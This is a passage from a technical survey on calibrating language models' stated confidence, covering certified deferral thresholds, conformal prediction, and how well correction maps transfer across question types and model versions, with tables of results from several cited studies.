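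| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 87.9% | 0.579 | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, misconceptions | 78.5% | 0.629 | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No combination passed with a limit of 10%. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5 14B, the main obstacle was sample size. It got only 8.2% of the science questions wrong, so it would meet the limit even if it answered all of them. But at that rate, 200 answers would contain about 16 errors, and the bound allows only eight with 20 thresholds, about the average number of different values the models stated. Even with a single threshold chosen in advance, the bound allows only 12. For an even chance of passing, this model would need about 750 questions with one threshold and about 2,200 with 20.

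Raising the threshold can lower the error rate only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence. Gemma 3 12B was slightly more accurate on the science questions than Qwen2.5 7B, yet Shen could not certify it even at a 20% error rate. Luck with the calibration questions may have contributed, since the two accuracies are so close. But Gemma's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so a higher threshold would have removed both in nearly equal proportion. The error rate would have stayed about the same, while the bound would have risen because fewer answers remained. Platt scaling could not help, because it does not change how the answers rank by confidence.

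Kotte gives a formula for the smallest share of answers that any method has to defer. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the limit is α, then

deferred share ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

A perfect ranking reaches this minimum because it defers only wrong answers. Qwen2.5 14B got 21.5% of the misconception questions wrong, so the minimum deferral rate is 1.9% for an error limit of 20%. With 1,000 questions, deferring 19 of the 215 wrong answers leaves 196 errors among 981 answers, or just under 20%. In Shen's test the certified threshold deferred 56.4% of the questions, partly because the ranking was weak and partly because the bound requires a margin.

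That margin was needed. If the same share of calibration answers lay above the threshold, about 87 were above it, and with 20 thresholds the bound allows at most seven errors among them, or 8%. The error rate on the test questions was 14.2%, so a user who relied on the calibration result alone would have expected little more than half as many errors as occurred.

Kotte also found that certification was rare on a larger scale, with token probabilities and agreement between samples as confidence scores. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, between 51 and 80 passed, depending on the bound. None of those that passed exceeded its error limit on the test questions in the main run. Kotte also combined several confidence scores by logistic regression, but this raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average and led to no certifications beyond those obtained with single scores.

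Another disadvantage of stated confidence is that it takes few different values and so offers few thresholds. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3 32B stated only eight values across a set of film reviews. One threshold deferred 23.6% of the reviews and gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next deferred 39.7% and gave 98.7%, so a user who needs 98% has to use the second threshold. Having few thresholds does make each test easier to pass, because the 5% is split among fewer tests. With eight thresholds, 49 answers without an error are enough to certify a limit of 10% on the error rate.

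### Guarantees that hold on average

*Conformal prediction* needs fewer labels but gives a weaker guarantee. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, used it to decide which texts a person should label, with news articles in 16 African languages and tweets in 14. Their model was a simple classifier based on words and letter sequences, not a large language model, but the method works with any model that gives a probability for each label. For a target of 90%, it has four steps:

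1. For each of n calibration texts, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
2. Sort these scores and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new text, keep every label whose score is no higher than this value.
4. If exactly one label remains, use it. Otherwise, send the text to a person.

*Coverage* is the share of new texts for which the correct label remains after step 3. With 20 calibration texts, the position in step 2 is 19. A new text's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 21 gaps around the 20 sorted scores, so the probability that it is no higher than the 19th is 19/21, or 90.5%. Vangala and Navya measured coverage of 90.4%.

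This figure is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a user has only one. The next table shows how much coverage varied between sets. The last column is calculated from the theoretical distribution of coverage, which also predicts the measured spreads.

| Labels per language | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.06 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 6% |
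| 200 | 0.02 | 2% |

A Clopper-Pearson certificate applies to the threshold from the user's own calibration set, with at most a 5% risk that the set was misleading. Certifying a 10% limit on the error rate therefore takes at least 29 labels, whereas conformal prediction can guarantee 90% average coverage with nine.

The two methods also limit different error rates. A Clopper-Pearson certificate limits the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The conformal method limits wrong automatic labels as a share of all texts, including those that go to a person. The difference is large when the system accepts few answers. With one threshold for all languages, Vangala and Navya's system labelled 9.3% of the tweets in Oromo, a language missing from its training data, and only 33.8% of those labels were right. But only 6.2% of all Oromo tweets received a wrong automatic label, which is within the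 guaranteed limit of 10%.

An average over groups can hide a failure in one of them. With the common threshold, coverage was 90.2% for all news articles but 77.5% for Somali ones. Separate thresholds brought coverage to between 89.1% and 91.0% for every news language, but the system then sent 43% of Somali articles to a person, up from 9.5%. Similarly, a certified limit on the error rate across all accepted answers can hold while the error rate in a rare regime is much higher. A guarantee for a particular regime requires a separate threshold and labels from that regime.

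### What voids a guarantee

Both guarantees assume that the calibration questions are a random sample of the questions to come, and even small departures from this can matter. Random splits of the tweet dataset gave 90% coverage. When Vangala and Navya calibrated on the official development set and tested on the official test set, coverage fell to 87.9% overall and to 79.8% for Moroccan Arabic. Changing the prompt, the model version or the mix of questions can also void a guarantee, as can using a threshold on a different task.

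The Clopper-Pearson bound also requires independent answers, so 29 questions from two templates are not enough. It does not apply directly to a sample in which the user has deliberately included more regime questions than occur in practice, but the user can certify separate error rates for the regime questions and the other questions.

Only some corrections can safely be fitted and certified on the same labels. Shen shows that one set of 200 questions can be used for both if the correction is a Platt map with a positive slope. Such a map preserves the order of the stated confidences, so they alone determine which answers lie above each possible threshold. This argument fails for isotonic regression, which uses the labels to decide which confidence values to merge.

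A correction for a regime also breaks the guarantee if it is fitted on the same questions used to certify the threshold, because the fitted discount or shift changes how the answers rank. The user therefore has to fit the correction on one set of questions and certify the threshold on another. Kotte proves that this preserves the guarantee for any score fixed in advance. When labels are scarce, however, the split leaves few questions for certification. If 100 of 200 questions are used for fitting, certifying an error rate of at most 10% on the other 100 allows no more than four errors, even if the user tests a single threshold and accepts every answer.

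Repeated attempts also void a certificate. If a threshold fails and the user labels another 50 questions and tests again, each attempt is a new chance to pass by luck. The user should fix the number of questions in advance or divide the 5% among the planned attempts. A certificate is also only as reliable as the grading, because it limits only how often answers disagree with the labels.

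## Applying a correction to other types of question

Labelling answers takes time, so someone who has corrected a model's confidence on one type of question will want to reuse the correction on the next. This works only if the model's answers at each stated confidence, such as 90%, are right as often as before. Questions about history and chemistry can share a correction if they meet this condition, even though the topics differ, while two sets of arithmetic problems may need different ones.

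### What has to stay the same

A correction map estimates how accurate answers are at each stated confidence c. Bayes' rule splits that accuracy, written as odds, into two factors:

odds of a correct answer at c = A / (1 − A) × P(c | correct) / P(c | wrong)

Here A is the model's overall accuracy on this type of question. The first factor sets the general level. The second is how much more often the model states confidence c when it is right than when it is wrong. A map carries over to another type of question if the product stays the same for every c.

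A correction can fail on other questions even if they differ only in difficulty. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for three quarters of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones, and 70% for the rest. Suppose also that these shares are the same on 1,000 easy problems, where its accuracy is 80%, and on 1,000 hard ones, where its accuracy is 40%.

| Problems | Stated | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
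|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 700 | 600 | 86% |
| Easy | 70% | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| Hard | 90% | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Hard | 70% | 400 | 100 | 25% |

A correction fitted on the easy problems lowers a stated confidence of 90% to 86% and one of 70% to 67%. On the hard problems, these corrected figures are 36 and 42 points too high. With a deferral threshold of 75%, the error rate among accepted answers rises from 14% on the easy problems to 50% on the hard ones. AUROC is 0.625 on both sets because it depends only on the distributions of confidence for right and wrong answers, which are the same in both.

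The map would still have worked if the model's confidence had fallen along with its accuracy. The model would have had to state some figures below 70%, because answers that are right 86% or 67% of the time cannot average 40%, however often it stated 70%. In Michael and colleagues' test with ages at death, the reasoning models' confidence followed difficulty fairly closely and the chat models' confidence followed it much less closely, so a correction for a chat model is probably harder to reuse.

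### Thresholds moved from science to misconceptions

Shen took the thresholds that five of the small models needed for an error rate of at most 20% on school science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions. All five exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, science | Accuracy, misconceptions | Misconception answers accepted | Wrong among accepted |
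|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 69.2% | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 78.5% | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 50.7% | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 67.1% | 99.4% | 32.6% |

Four of the thresholds accepted nearly every answer, and the error rate among accepted answers was within 0.3 points of the rate for all answers. Three of these models got fewer than 20% of the science questions wrong, so Shen's rule, which picks the lowest threshold that meets the limit, could accept everything. A threshold found this way shows that the first task was easy but gives almost no information about the confidence at which errors become common.

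The best temperatures differed just as much. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions, which turns a stated 90% into 91%, and 8.94 on the misconceptions, which turns it into 56%. For Gemma 3 4B, the best temperatures were 3.24 and 57.8.

Shen also fitted a separate temperature for each task and moved only the threshold. This helped Gemma 3 12B, which then exceeded the limit by 0.9 points instead of 12.6, although it accepted only 34.8% of the answers. The two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B did no better than before, and Gemma 3 4B accepted no answers. Llama's AUROC on the misconceptions was 0.519, so no threshold could have selected a much more accurate group of answers. Gemma 3 12B's AUROC was 0.640, high enough for a threshold to select somewhat more accurate answers.

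This is a severe test, because TruthfulQA consists of questions written to mislead. Using one threshold for two sets of school science questions would probably be safer.

### From easy problems to hard ones and back

Ma and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to changing difficulty alone. They used two sets of word problems, GSM8K and GSMHard, which repeats GSM8K problems with much larger numbers. Llama 3.1 8B solved 82.4% of GSM8K and 35.0% of GSMHard, and Qwen3 4B solved 93.8% and 70.1%. For the confidence score, they used the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. They fitted isotonic regression and temperature scaling on each set and applied the maps unchanged to the other. The table gives the ECE on the set where they tested each map, and the last column gives the ECE after fitting a new map on that set.

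| Model and map | Direction | No correction | Moved map | New map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, isotonic | Easy to hard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Llama, temperature | Easy to hard | 0.622 | 0.539 | 0.091 |
| Qwen, isotonic | Easy to hard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, temperature | Easy to hard | 0.298 | 0.244 | 0.131 |
| Llama, isotonic | Hard to easy | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| Llama, temperature | Hard to easy | 0.166 | 0.379 | 0.080 |
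| Qwen, isotonic | Hard to easy | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.019 |
| Qwen, temperature | Hard to easy | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.044 |

Maps from the easier problems improved calibration on the harder ones in all four tests, but by only 15% to 37% as much as a new map would have. Maps from the harder problems worsened calibration on the easier ones in three of the four tests.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this asymmetry. Suppose that a model is overconfident by g₁ points on the old questions and by g₂ on the new ones, and that the correction lowers confidence by g₁ everywhere. The remaining gap is |g₂ − g₁|. This is smaller than g₂, the gap without any correction, only if

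0 < g₁ < 2 · g₂

So a correction moved to another type of question helps if the old and new gaps have the same direction and the old gap is less than twice as large as the new one. Llama's ECE was 0.166 on the easy set and 0.622 on the hard one. A correction fitted on the easy set is too weak for the hard set but still useful. One fitted on the hard set lowers confidence on the easy set by almost four times as much as it should. If we use ECE to approximate the gap, the rule correctly predicts whether the correction helps in seven of the eight tests.

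The exception is Qwen's temperature for the hard problems, which slightly improved its calibration on the easy ones. In this study the temperature acts on the model's raw scores for every possible next token, so its effect depends on how far the chosen token is ahead of the others. That lead was presumably larger on the easy problems, so the temperature lowered Qwen's confidence less. Isotonic regression uses only the final probability, which was close to 100% for nearly all answers, so it gave the easy answers an average of about 63%, roughly the right confidence for the hard ones. A correction for stated confidence can't use raw scores either, so this exception may not apply to it.

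ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but a user who sends answers below a confidence threshold to a human may find one worse than the other. The maps fitted on hard problems made Llama's stated confidence far too low on easy ones, so the human would waste time checking correct answers. The maps fitted on easy problems improved Llama's calibration on the hard set but left its ECE above 0.4. Nearly all of that was overconfidence, so many wrong answers would still pass the threshold.

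### When a moved correction works

In one study, corrections fitted on one set of questions also worked on other sets in nearly every combination. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, corrected the confidence that an answer's wording conveys, for example through "probably" or "I believe". Three small language models rated how sure each answer sounded, Platt scaling corrected the result, and another model rewrote the answer with hedges that matched the corrected figure. Yeh and colleagues fitted the correction on 30% of each question set, then tested it on the remaining 70% and on the other sets. The table shows how much the correction reduced a variant of ECE in the rewritten answers, averaged over five open models.

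| Map fitted on | Overconfidence there | Reduction on SQuAD 2.0 | Reduction on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 5 points | 21% | 12% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 29 points | 43% | 35% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 36 points | 47% | 40% |

The models were overconfident by similar amounts on reading comprehension and popular misconceptions, even though the topics have little in common, and each map worked about as well on the other set as on its own. The map from the exam questions helped less because it had only a small gap to correct. Yeh and colleagues also attribute the success to the models being overconfident on all three sets.

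They also report that maps from the other two sets reduced the error on the exam questions, sometimes by more than the exam questions' own map. This is surprising, since a map fitted to a gap of 29 or 36 points should lower confidence far too much where the gap is only 5. They suggest that a set with a small gap provides little information for fitting a map, while a set with a large gap produces a more decisive correction. The published figures are too inconsistent to resolve this. For the exam questions, the percentage and absolute reductions imply a different starting error for each of the three maps, about 0.21, 0.18 and 0.33. For the other two test sets, the starting errors agree.

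The wording of a question can change while its content stays the same. Khan and Misri altered the text of four question sets in six ways, including typing errors, missing halves and capital letters throughout, and applied a map fitted on the clean text. Capital letters did the most damage. They cut the accuracy of the small model Laya from 68% to 50% and raised its average ECE within groups from 0.170 to 0.260. The map from the clean text brought this down to 0.169, and a map fitted on the altered text reached 0.116. The old map therefore recovered 63% of the possible improvement:

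(0.260 − 0.169) / (0.260 − 0.116) = 0.63

On a retrained version of the model, the same calculation gives only 38%. Both figures are probably optimistic, because Khan and Misri fitted the clean map on the same questions they then altered, whereas new questions in capital letters would also differ in content.

Their test with one question set held out at a time changes the content of the questions. Applying Laya's separate temperatures, fitted on the other sets, to the held-out set lowered ECE on five sets and raised it on two. On one of those two, a set in 12 languages, ECE rose from 0.058 to 0.092. Laya was already nearly calibrated there, with an average confidence of 59.5% and an accuracy of 61.2%, so a correction fitted on other sets had little to improve and could easily make calibration worse. Khan and Misri repeated the comparison on 33 versions of the model. Separate temperatures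 reduced the error in 31 of them when the test questions came from the same sets as the calibration questions, but in only 21 when the test questions came from a set left out of the fit.

### The ranking carries over better than the level

The experiments so far applied maps that take a single score as input to other types of question. More complex predictors of correctness combine several signals. Xu and colleagues tested one of these, TRACE+, a logistic regression on changes in a model's uncertainty as it writes. They fitted it on three tasks, then checked separately whether its ranking of answers and its probabilities remained accurate on the fourth. The table compares the results with those from a regression fitted on the test task's own labels.

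| Test task | AUROC, own labels | AUROC, other tasks' labels | Brier, own labels | Brier, other tasks' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLQA (questions in several languages) | 0.803 | 0.814 | 0.173 | 0.347 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.864 | 0.842 | 0.124 | 0.140 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.847 | 0.832 | 0.160 | 0.169 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.654 | 0.659 | 0.091 | 0.212 |

AUROC changed by no more than 0.022 in any task. The Brier score barely rose on arithmetic and trivia, but it doubled on MLQA and more than doubled on TruthfulQA. If the ranking is about equally good in both cases, most of the increase comes from probabilities that are too high or too low. The square root of the increase gives a rough estimate of this error, which is 42 percentage points on MLQA and 35 on TruthfulQA, compared with 13 on SVAMP and 9 on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, always stating the average accuracy would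 have given a Brier score of 0.094.

Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in accuracy between the tasks, which is the first factor in the formula above. The second factor changed little, because their signals of uncertainty kept about the same meaning from task to task. But a regression trained on three tasks has a constant that suits their average accuracy. On the two tasks where this constant was badly wrong, TRACE+ had a higher Brier score than the best of the simpler methods that Xu and colleagues transferred in the same way, so its additional signals did not make up for the wrong constant.

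Kale found a limit to how well even learned signals transfer, using the predictors that read a model's internal state before it answers and imitate a teacher. Kale trained these predictors on some question sets and tested them on another from the same domain, where they had a lower ECE than predictors trained directly on right and wrong answers. The advantage was clearest for factual recall and smallest for mathematics. The teacher-trained predictors did much worse when moved between domains, for instance from factual recall to mathematics.

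The success within domains was shown only over a limited range of accuracy. Kale had balanced the question sets, which kept accuracy between 35% and 65%, so the test left out the large changes in accuracy that caused problems for TRACE+. On ordinary question sets, where a model might solve 95% of one and 50% of the next, the same predictors would probably need a new constant.

Transferring the ranking is also useful only if the ranking was good to begin with. In Shen's tests, Qwen2.5 7B's AUROC was 0.579 on the science questions and 0.581 on the misconceptions, so its ranking transferred almost perfectly but was of little use on either task.

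### Resetting the level with a few labels

If the ranking carries over, a user can keep the old map and change only its level. The following is again plain arithmetic and assumes that the second factor in the formula is the same for both types of question. The log-odds of every corrected confidence then have to move by the same amount:

shift = logit(new accuracy) − logit(old accuracy)

In the example with easy and hard problems, accuracy fell from 80% to 40%. The shift is −0.41 − 1.39 = −1.79, which divides the odds by six. This changes the old map's 86% to 50% and its 67% to 25%, which are the true accuracies on the hard problems.

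The only new quantity to estimate is the accuracy on the new questions. With 24 labelled answers, its standard error is about 10 percentage points. Fitting a new map takes more labelled answers. The equivalent for Platt scaling is to keep the fitted slope and refit the constant. This also works for a correction with regime indicators, as long as the regimes still differ from ordinary questions by the same amount.

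The assumption fails if the model's confidence is less informative on the new questions. Suppose that on the hard problems the model had stated 90% for half of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. The corrected confidence should then be 40% for every answer, but the shifted map would still return 50% for some and 25% for others. A few dozen labels are enough to detect such a failure only if it is large.

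### Estimating the level from unlabelled questions

New questions without answers are usually plentiful, and in principle they can be used to estimate the level. In the example, the share of answers at 90% is 0.75A + 0.5(1 − A), which equals 0.5 + 0.25A. If the model states 90% for 60% of the new questions, A must be 40%. This method is sensitive to chance, because dividing by 0.25 multiplies any error in the observed share by four. With 20 unlabelled answers, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is 44 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. It takes about 380 unlabelled answers to estimate accuracy as precisely as 24 labelled ones do. If the model's confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, this method cannot estimate accuracy, however many unlabelled answers are available.

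The text of the questions can supply what the confidence lacks. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) built on this in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*. They trained a separate model, the recalibrator, to look at a few unlabelled questions and predict the right correction for questions of that kind. Training has three steps:

1. Mix labelled questions from several topics in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history, to create many artificial question types.
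2. For each mixture, use the labels to compute how accurate the model's answers are above each possible confidence threshold.
3. Show the recalibrator a few questions from the mixture, without the labels, and train it to predict this curve.

Afterwards, the recalibrator needs only a sample of questions of a new type to return a correction and a threshold. With 20 unlabelled questions, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Google's PaLM 2 Large on MMLU by 16% compared with temperature scaling. This reduction is relative, so an ECE of 0.100 with temperature scaling would become 0.084.

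The method saves labels on each new type of question but requires many beforehand, because someone has to grade the model's answers on all the training topics. It also assumes that new types resemble mixtures of the old ones. If a model is weak on local news in Marathi and the training topics contained nothing similar, the recalibrator cannot estimate that weakness from 20 unlabelled questions.

Later methods that don't use labels have mostly taken the level of confidence from another model. Kong and colleagues' *Calibration without Ground Truth* uses a better-calibrated reference model, such as the base version of the same model, to correct the version trained to follow instructions. Tan and colleagues' *BaseCal* (2026) also starts from the base model. Both approaches suit open models, because providers of commercial models rarely offer the base version.

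The most recent transfer experiments again support using labelled data. Because of the results above, Xu and colleagues keep a small labelled sample from the target task in their standard method. Ma and colleagues advise matching the calibration questions to the new ones in difficulty.

### When to refit

A user should check a correction whenever questions come from a new source or change in format, language or difficulty. A shift in the model's stated confidence is another warning sign, but steady confidence doesn't show that the correction still works. In Shen's tests, the median stated confidence stayed high on both tasks while accuracy fell by up to 31 points.

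The check uses about 50 labelled answers, drawn at random from the new questions and collected with the old prompt. The user compares the accuracy of these answers with the average corrected confidence. For 50 answers with an accuracy near 60%, the earlier rule of 1.4 standard errors means the level is worth changing only if the gap exceeds 10 points. With this threshold, the check detects a true gap of 20 points about 93% of the time and a gap of 10 points about half the time. It also wrongly flags about one in six maps that need no change, so if the gap is close to 10 points, it is worth labelling more answers before deciding whether to change the level.

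| Result on the new answers | What to do |
|---|---|
| Gap below 10 points | Keep the map |
| Larger gap, similar at high and low confidence | Keep the slope and reset the constant |
| Larger gap, clearly different at high and low confidence | Label 100 or more answers and refit the map |
| Confident answers no more accurate than the others | Use one fixed confidence for this type of question |

With 25 answers in each half, a difference in accuracy between the high-confidence and low-confidence halves is clear only if it is about 30 percentage points or more. If the difference is smaller, resetting the constant is the better choice because it requires estimating only one number. A certified threshold needs new labels from the new type of question even if the map passes the check.

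If the new questions have no labels yet, it still helps to know whether they are likely to be harder or easier than the old ones. If they are probably harder, the old correction is better than none, but the corrected confidence is likely to be too high, so the user should raise the threshold for accepting answers or send all answers to a human. If they are probably easier, the old correction may lower confidence too much. This mostly means extra reviewing, and the reviewers' verdicts on the deferred answers can supply some of the missing labels, provided the reviewers also grade a random sample of the accepted answers.

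## Applying a correction to other models

Developers update their models often, and a user who has corrected one version's confidence will want to reuse the correction on the next. The correction can fail even if the questions, prompt and grading stay the same, because it depends on how the model uses the confidence scale and how often it makes the kind of error being corrected. A new model can differ in either.

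### When a newer model makes fewer errors

In the earlier regime, the model states 90% and is right 54% of the time, so ρ is 0.4. If the next version makes half as many errors there, its error rate falls from 46% to 23% and its accuracy rises to 77%. If it still states 90%, the right value of ρ is 1 − 0.77/0.90 = 0.14. The old discount would still lower 90% to 54%, which is 23 points too low, while the uncorrected confidence would be only 13 points too high.

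| New version | Stated | Correct | Right ρ | Confidence after the old discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 54% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Half the errors | 90% | 77% | 0.14 | 54% |
| Same errors, more cautious | 70% | 54% | 0.23 | 42% |
| Half the errors, more cautious | 80% | 77% | 0.04 | 48% |

If the new version still states 90%, the old discount is worse than no correction once accuracy exceeds 72%, the midpoint between 54% and 90%. The new version reaches that point by making about 40% fewer errors in the regime, which lowers its error rate to 28%. With a deferral threshold of 75%, applying the old discount would send every answer in the second row to a human, although 77% of them are right.

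An update can also make calibration worse, in which case the old discount is too weak. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite worse calibrated than Google's previous generation of models. They also found that GPT-5's Brier score worsened from 0.117 with standard reasoning effort to 0.141 with low effort. A user who lowers the effort to save money should therefore check the correction as if the model had changed.

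### Each model uses the scale in its own way

One model may routinely state 90% confidence while another rarely does. On the task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, stated confidence was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. The models differed greatly and consistently in average confidence, and for five of the six, higher confidence either had no relation to being right or went with being wrong.

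Models from one family can differ just as much. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compared versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two language tasks. The two smaller versions' stated confidence averaged about 99%, while the largest version tended to be underconfident. Reducing confidence by an amount that suited the smaller versions would have made the largest one's calibration worse.

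Two models may state similar confidence but differ in accuracy. In Shen's tests, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters answered 75.0% of the science questions correctly and was overconfident by about 23 points, which gives a ρ of 0.23. The version with 14 billion parameters answered 91.8% correctly and was almost calibrated. Applying the smaller version's discount to the larger one would lower the larger one's average confidence to about 70%, more than 20 points below its accuracy.

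Newer models can need much smaller corrections. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on telling generated portraits from photographs. In June 2026, the stated confidence of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick averaged 87.5% and its accuracy was 58.3%, so its ρ was 0.33. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leaders in July, was overconfident by only 0.1 percentage points. Applying Maverick's discount to GPT-5.6 Sol would lower a stated 90% to 60%.

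But GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about 16 points in the audit with buried evidence described earlier. Good calibration on one task is therefore no reason to drop a new model's correction on another.

### Maps exchanged between Llama and Qwen

Besides moving maps between easy and hard word problems, Ma and colleagues applied maps fitted on Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3 4B and vice versa, keeping the problem set the same. Confidence was again the average probability of the answer's tokens. The table gives the ECE of the model each map was applied to.

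| Problems and map | Direction | No correction | Other model's map | Own map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, isotonic | Llama to Qwen | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.077 |
| Hard, temperature | Llama to Qwen | 0.298 | 0.295 | 0.131 |
| Hard, isotonic | Qwen to Llama | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.064 |
| Hard, temperature | Qwen to Llama | 0.622 | 0.304 | 0.091 |
| Easy, isotonic | Llama to Qwen | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
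| Easy, temperature | Llama to Qwen | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.044 |
| Easy, isotonic | Qwen to Llama | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.056 |
| Easy, temperature | Qwen to Llama | 0.166 | 0.824 | 0.080 |

On the hard problems, where both models were very overconfident, every map fitted to one model helped the other, although Llama's temperature barely lowered Qwen's ECE. On the easy problems, Llama's maps did not help Qwen, and Qwen's maps raised Llama's ECE by 0.46 and 0.66.

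The size of the overconfidence does not explain this pattern. The earlier rule, that a moved correction helps if the old gap is less than twice the new one, is right in only two of these eight tests. It predicts, for instance, that Qwen's maps for the easy problems would help Llama, because Qwen's gap was smaller. The rule depends on a map lowering all confidence figures by about the same amount, which is unlikely when the two models' figures lie in different ranges.

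An isotonic map can fail when it is applied to another model. Llama solved 82.4% of the easy problems, but its ECE and Brier score after the exchange are both consistent with a corrected confidence of about 20% for nearly every answer. Qwen's confidence was almost always very close to 100%, so slightly lower values probably occurred mostly when it was wrong. Qwen's map would then have given these values a low corrected confidence, although they were normal for Llama. The same problem can occur with stated confidence. If one model states 100% by default and 95% only when in doubt, its map will lower the confidence too much for a model that states 95% by default.

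The temperature failed for a different reason. Llama's ECE of 0.824 equals its accuracy, so the corrected confidence must have been close to zero. In this study, the temperature divides the raw scores of all possible next tokens. If the chosen token scores 20 points higher than each of 100,000 others, its probability is 99.98%. Qwen's temperature of 3.9 reduces that lead to about 5 points, and the probability falls to 0.2% because there are so many other tokens. With an original lead of 60 points, the probability would still be 98% after the correction. A temperature applied to stated confidence cannot fail this badly, because it never moves a confidence from one side of 50% to the other.

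### One temperature for several models

Shen compared shared and separate temperatures for the stated confidence of small models. The comparison covers eight models, in the 14 combinations of model and task where the search for a temperature did not end at its upper limit.

| Temperatures | Number fitted | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.224 |
| One for all combinations | 1 | 0.157 |
| One for each task | 2 | 0.155 |
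| One for each model and task | 14 | 0.072 |

A single shared temperature achieved 44% of the improvement that 14 separate temperatures did. It helped because most of the models were overconfident. Using two shared temperatures instead, one for each task, made almost no difference.

Shen concludes that knowing the task alone "buys almost nothing" while knowing the model halves the error. The second claim goes too far, because Shen did not test one temperature for each model across both tasks. The error fell from 0.155 to 0.072 when the model was known as well as the task, but some of that drop may come from the particular combination of the two. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, needed very different temperatures on the two tasks. The experiment therefore supports fitting a correction for each combination of model and task.

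### A reference model in place of labels

A user without labels for a new model might have another model whose confidence is reliable. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong and colleagues use such a *reference model* to correct a stronger but less well-calibrated one. They assume that the reference model is calibrated and that both models have answered the same unlabelled questions.

In their example, two models forecast whether an investment will double in value. The stronger model gives 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%. The reference always gives 50%. They cannot both be calibrated, and by assumption the reference is, so the stronger model must be wrong. The correction has two steps:

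1. Find all the true success rates that would make the reference calibrated. Here the rates in the two halves must average 50%.
2. Among these, choose the rates closest to the stronger model's figures. With squared distance, they are 20% and 80%.

This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 as long as the true rates average 50%. If they are 30% and 70%, for example, the change makes the second forecast worse but improves the first by more. A reference that uses several levels of confidence gives one such condition for each level, which further restricts the possible rates. Once the map is fitted, the user no longer needs the reference.

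The method can correct only errors that contradict the reference. If the reference had always given 40%, it would have matched the stronger model's average, and the method would have left the 10% and 70% unchanged even if the true rates were 30% and 50%.

A wrong reference can also do harm. Suppose that the true average is 40%, so the reference's 50% is too high. Moving the forecasts to 20% and 80% then raises the Brier score by 0.01. In this example, the correction helps whenever the true average is above 45%, so the reference does not have to be perfect, only closer to the truth than the stronger model. Kong and colleagues prove a general bound:

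improvement ≥ A − B · √ε

Here A is the guaranteed improvement with a perfect reference, ε is the reference's average calibration error, and B grows with the size of the correction. The square root makes the bound cautious, since even an ε of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed improvement by a tenth of B.

The method was tested on three open models trained to follow instructions, each with its own base version as the reference. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) on two sets of multiple-choice questions, with confidence again taken from token probabilities.

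| Model and question set | No correction | Reference itself | Corrected from the reference | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.127 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.136 | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.253 | 0.021 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.210 | 0.036 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
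| Ministral 3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.169 | 0.135 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

The correction reduced ECE by at least 47% in all six tests, and in three of them it reduced ECE more than a temperature fitted on labels did. On Brier score, the temperature was better in four tests and the two methods were almost equal in one. The correction was clearly better only for Ministral on CommonsenseQA.

Llama had the best-calibrated reference on both question sets but ended with the highest ECE. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the base version's unusually low confidence on many questions, which made it uninformative. They also tried a reference that shuffles the options and gives each the same probability. This reference is calibrated by construction but reduced ECE much less than the base versions did. A good reference must therefore be informative as well as calibrated.

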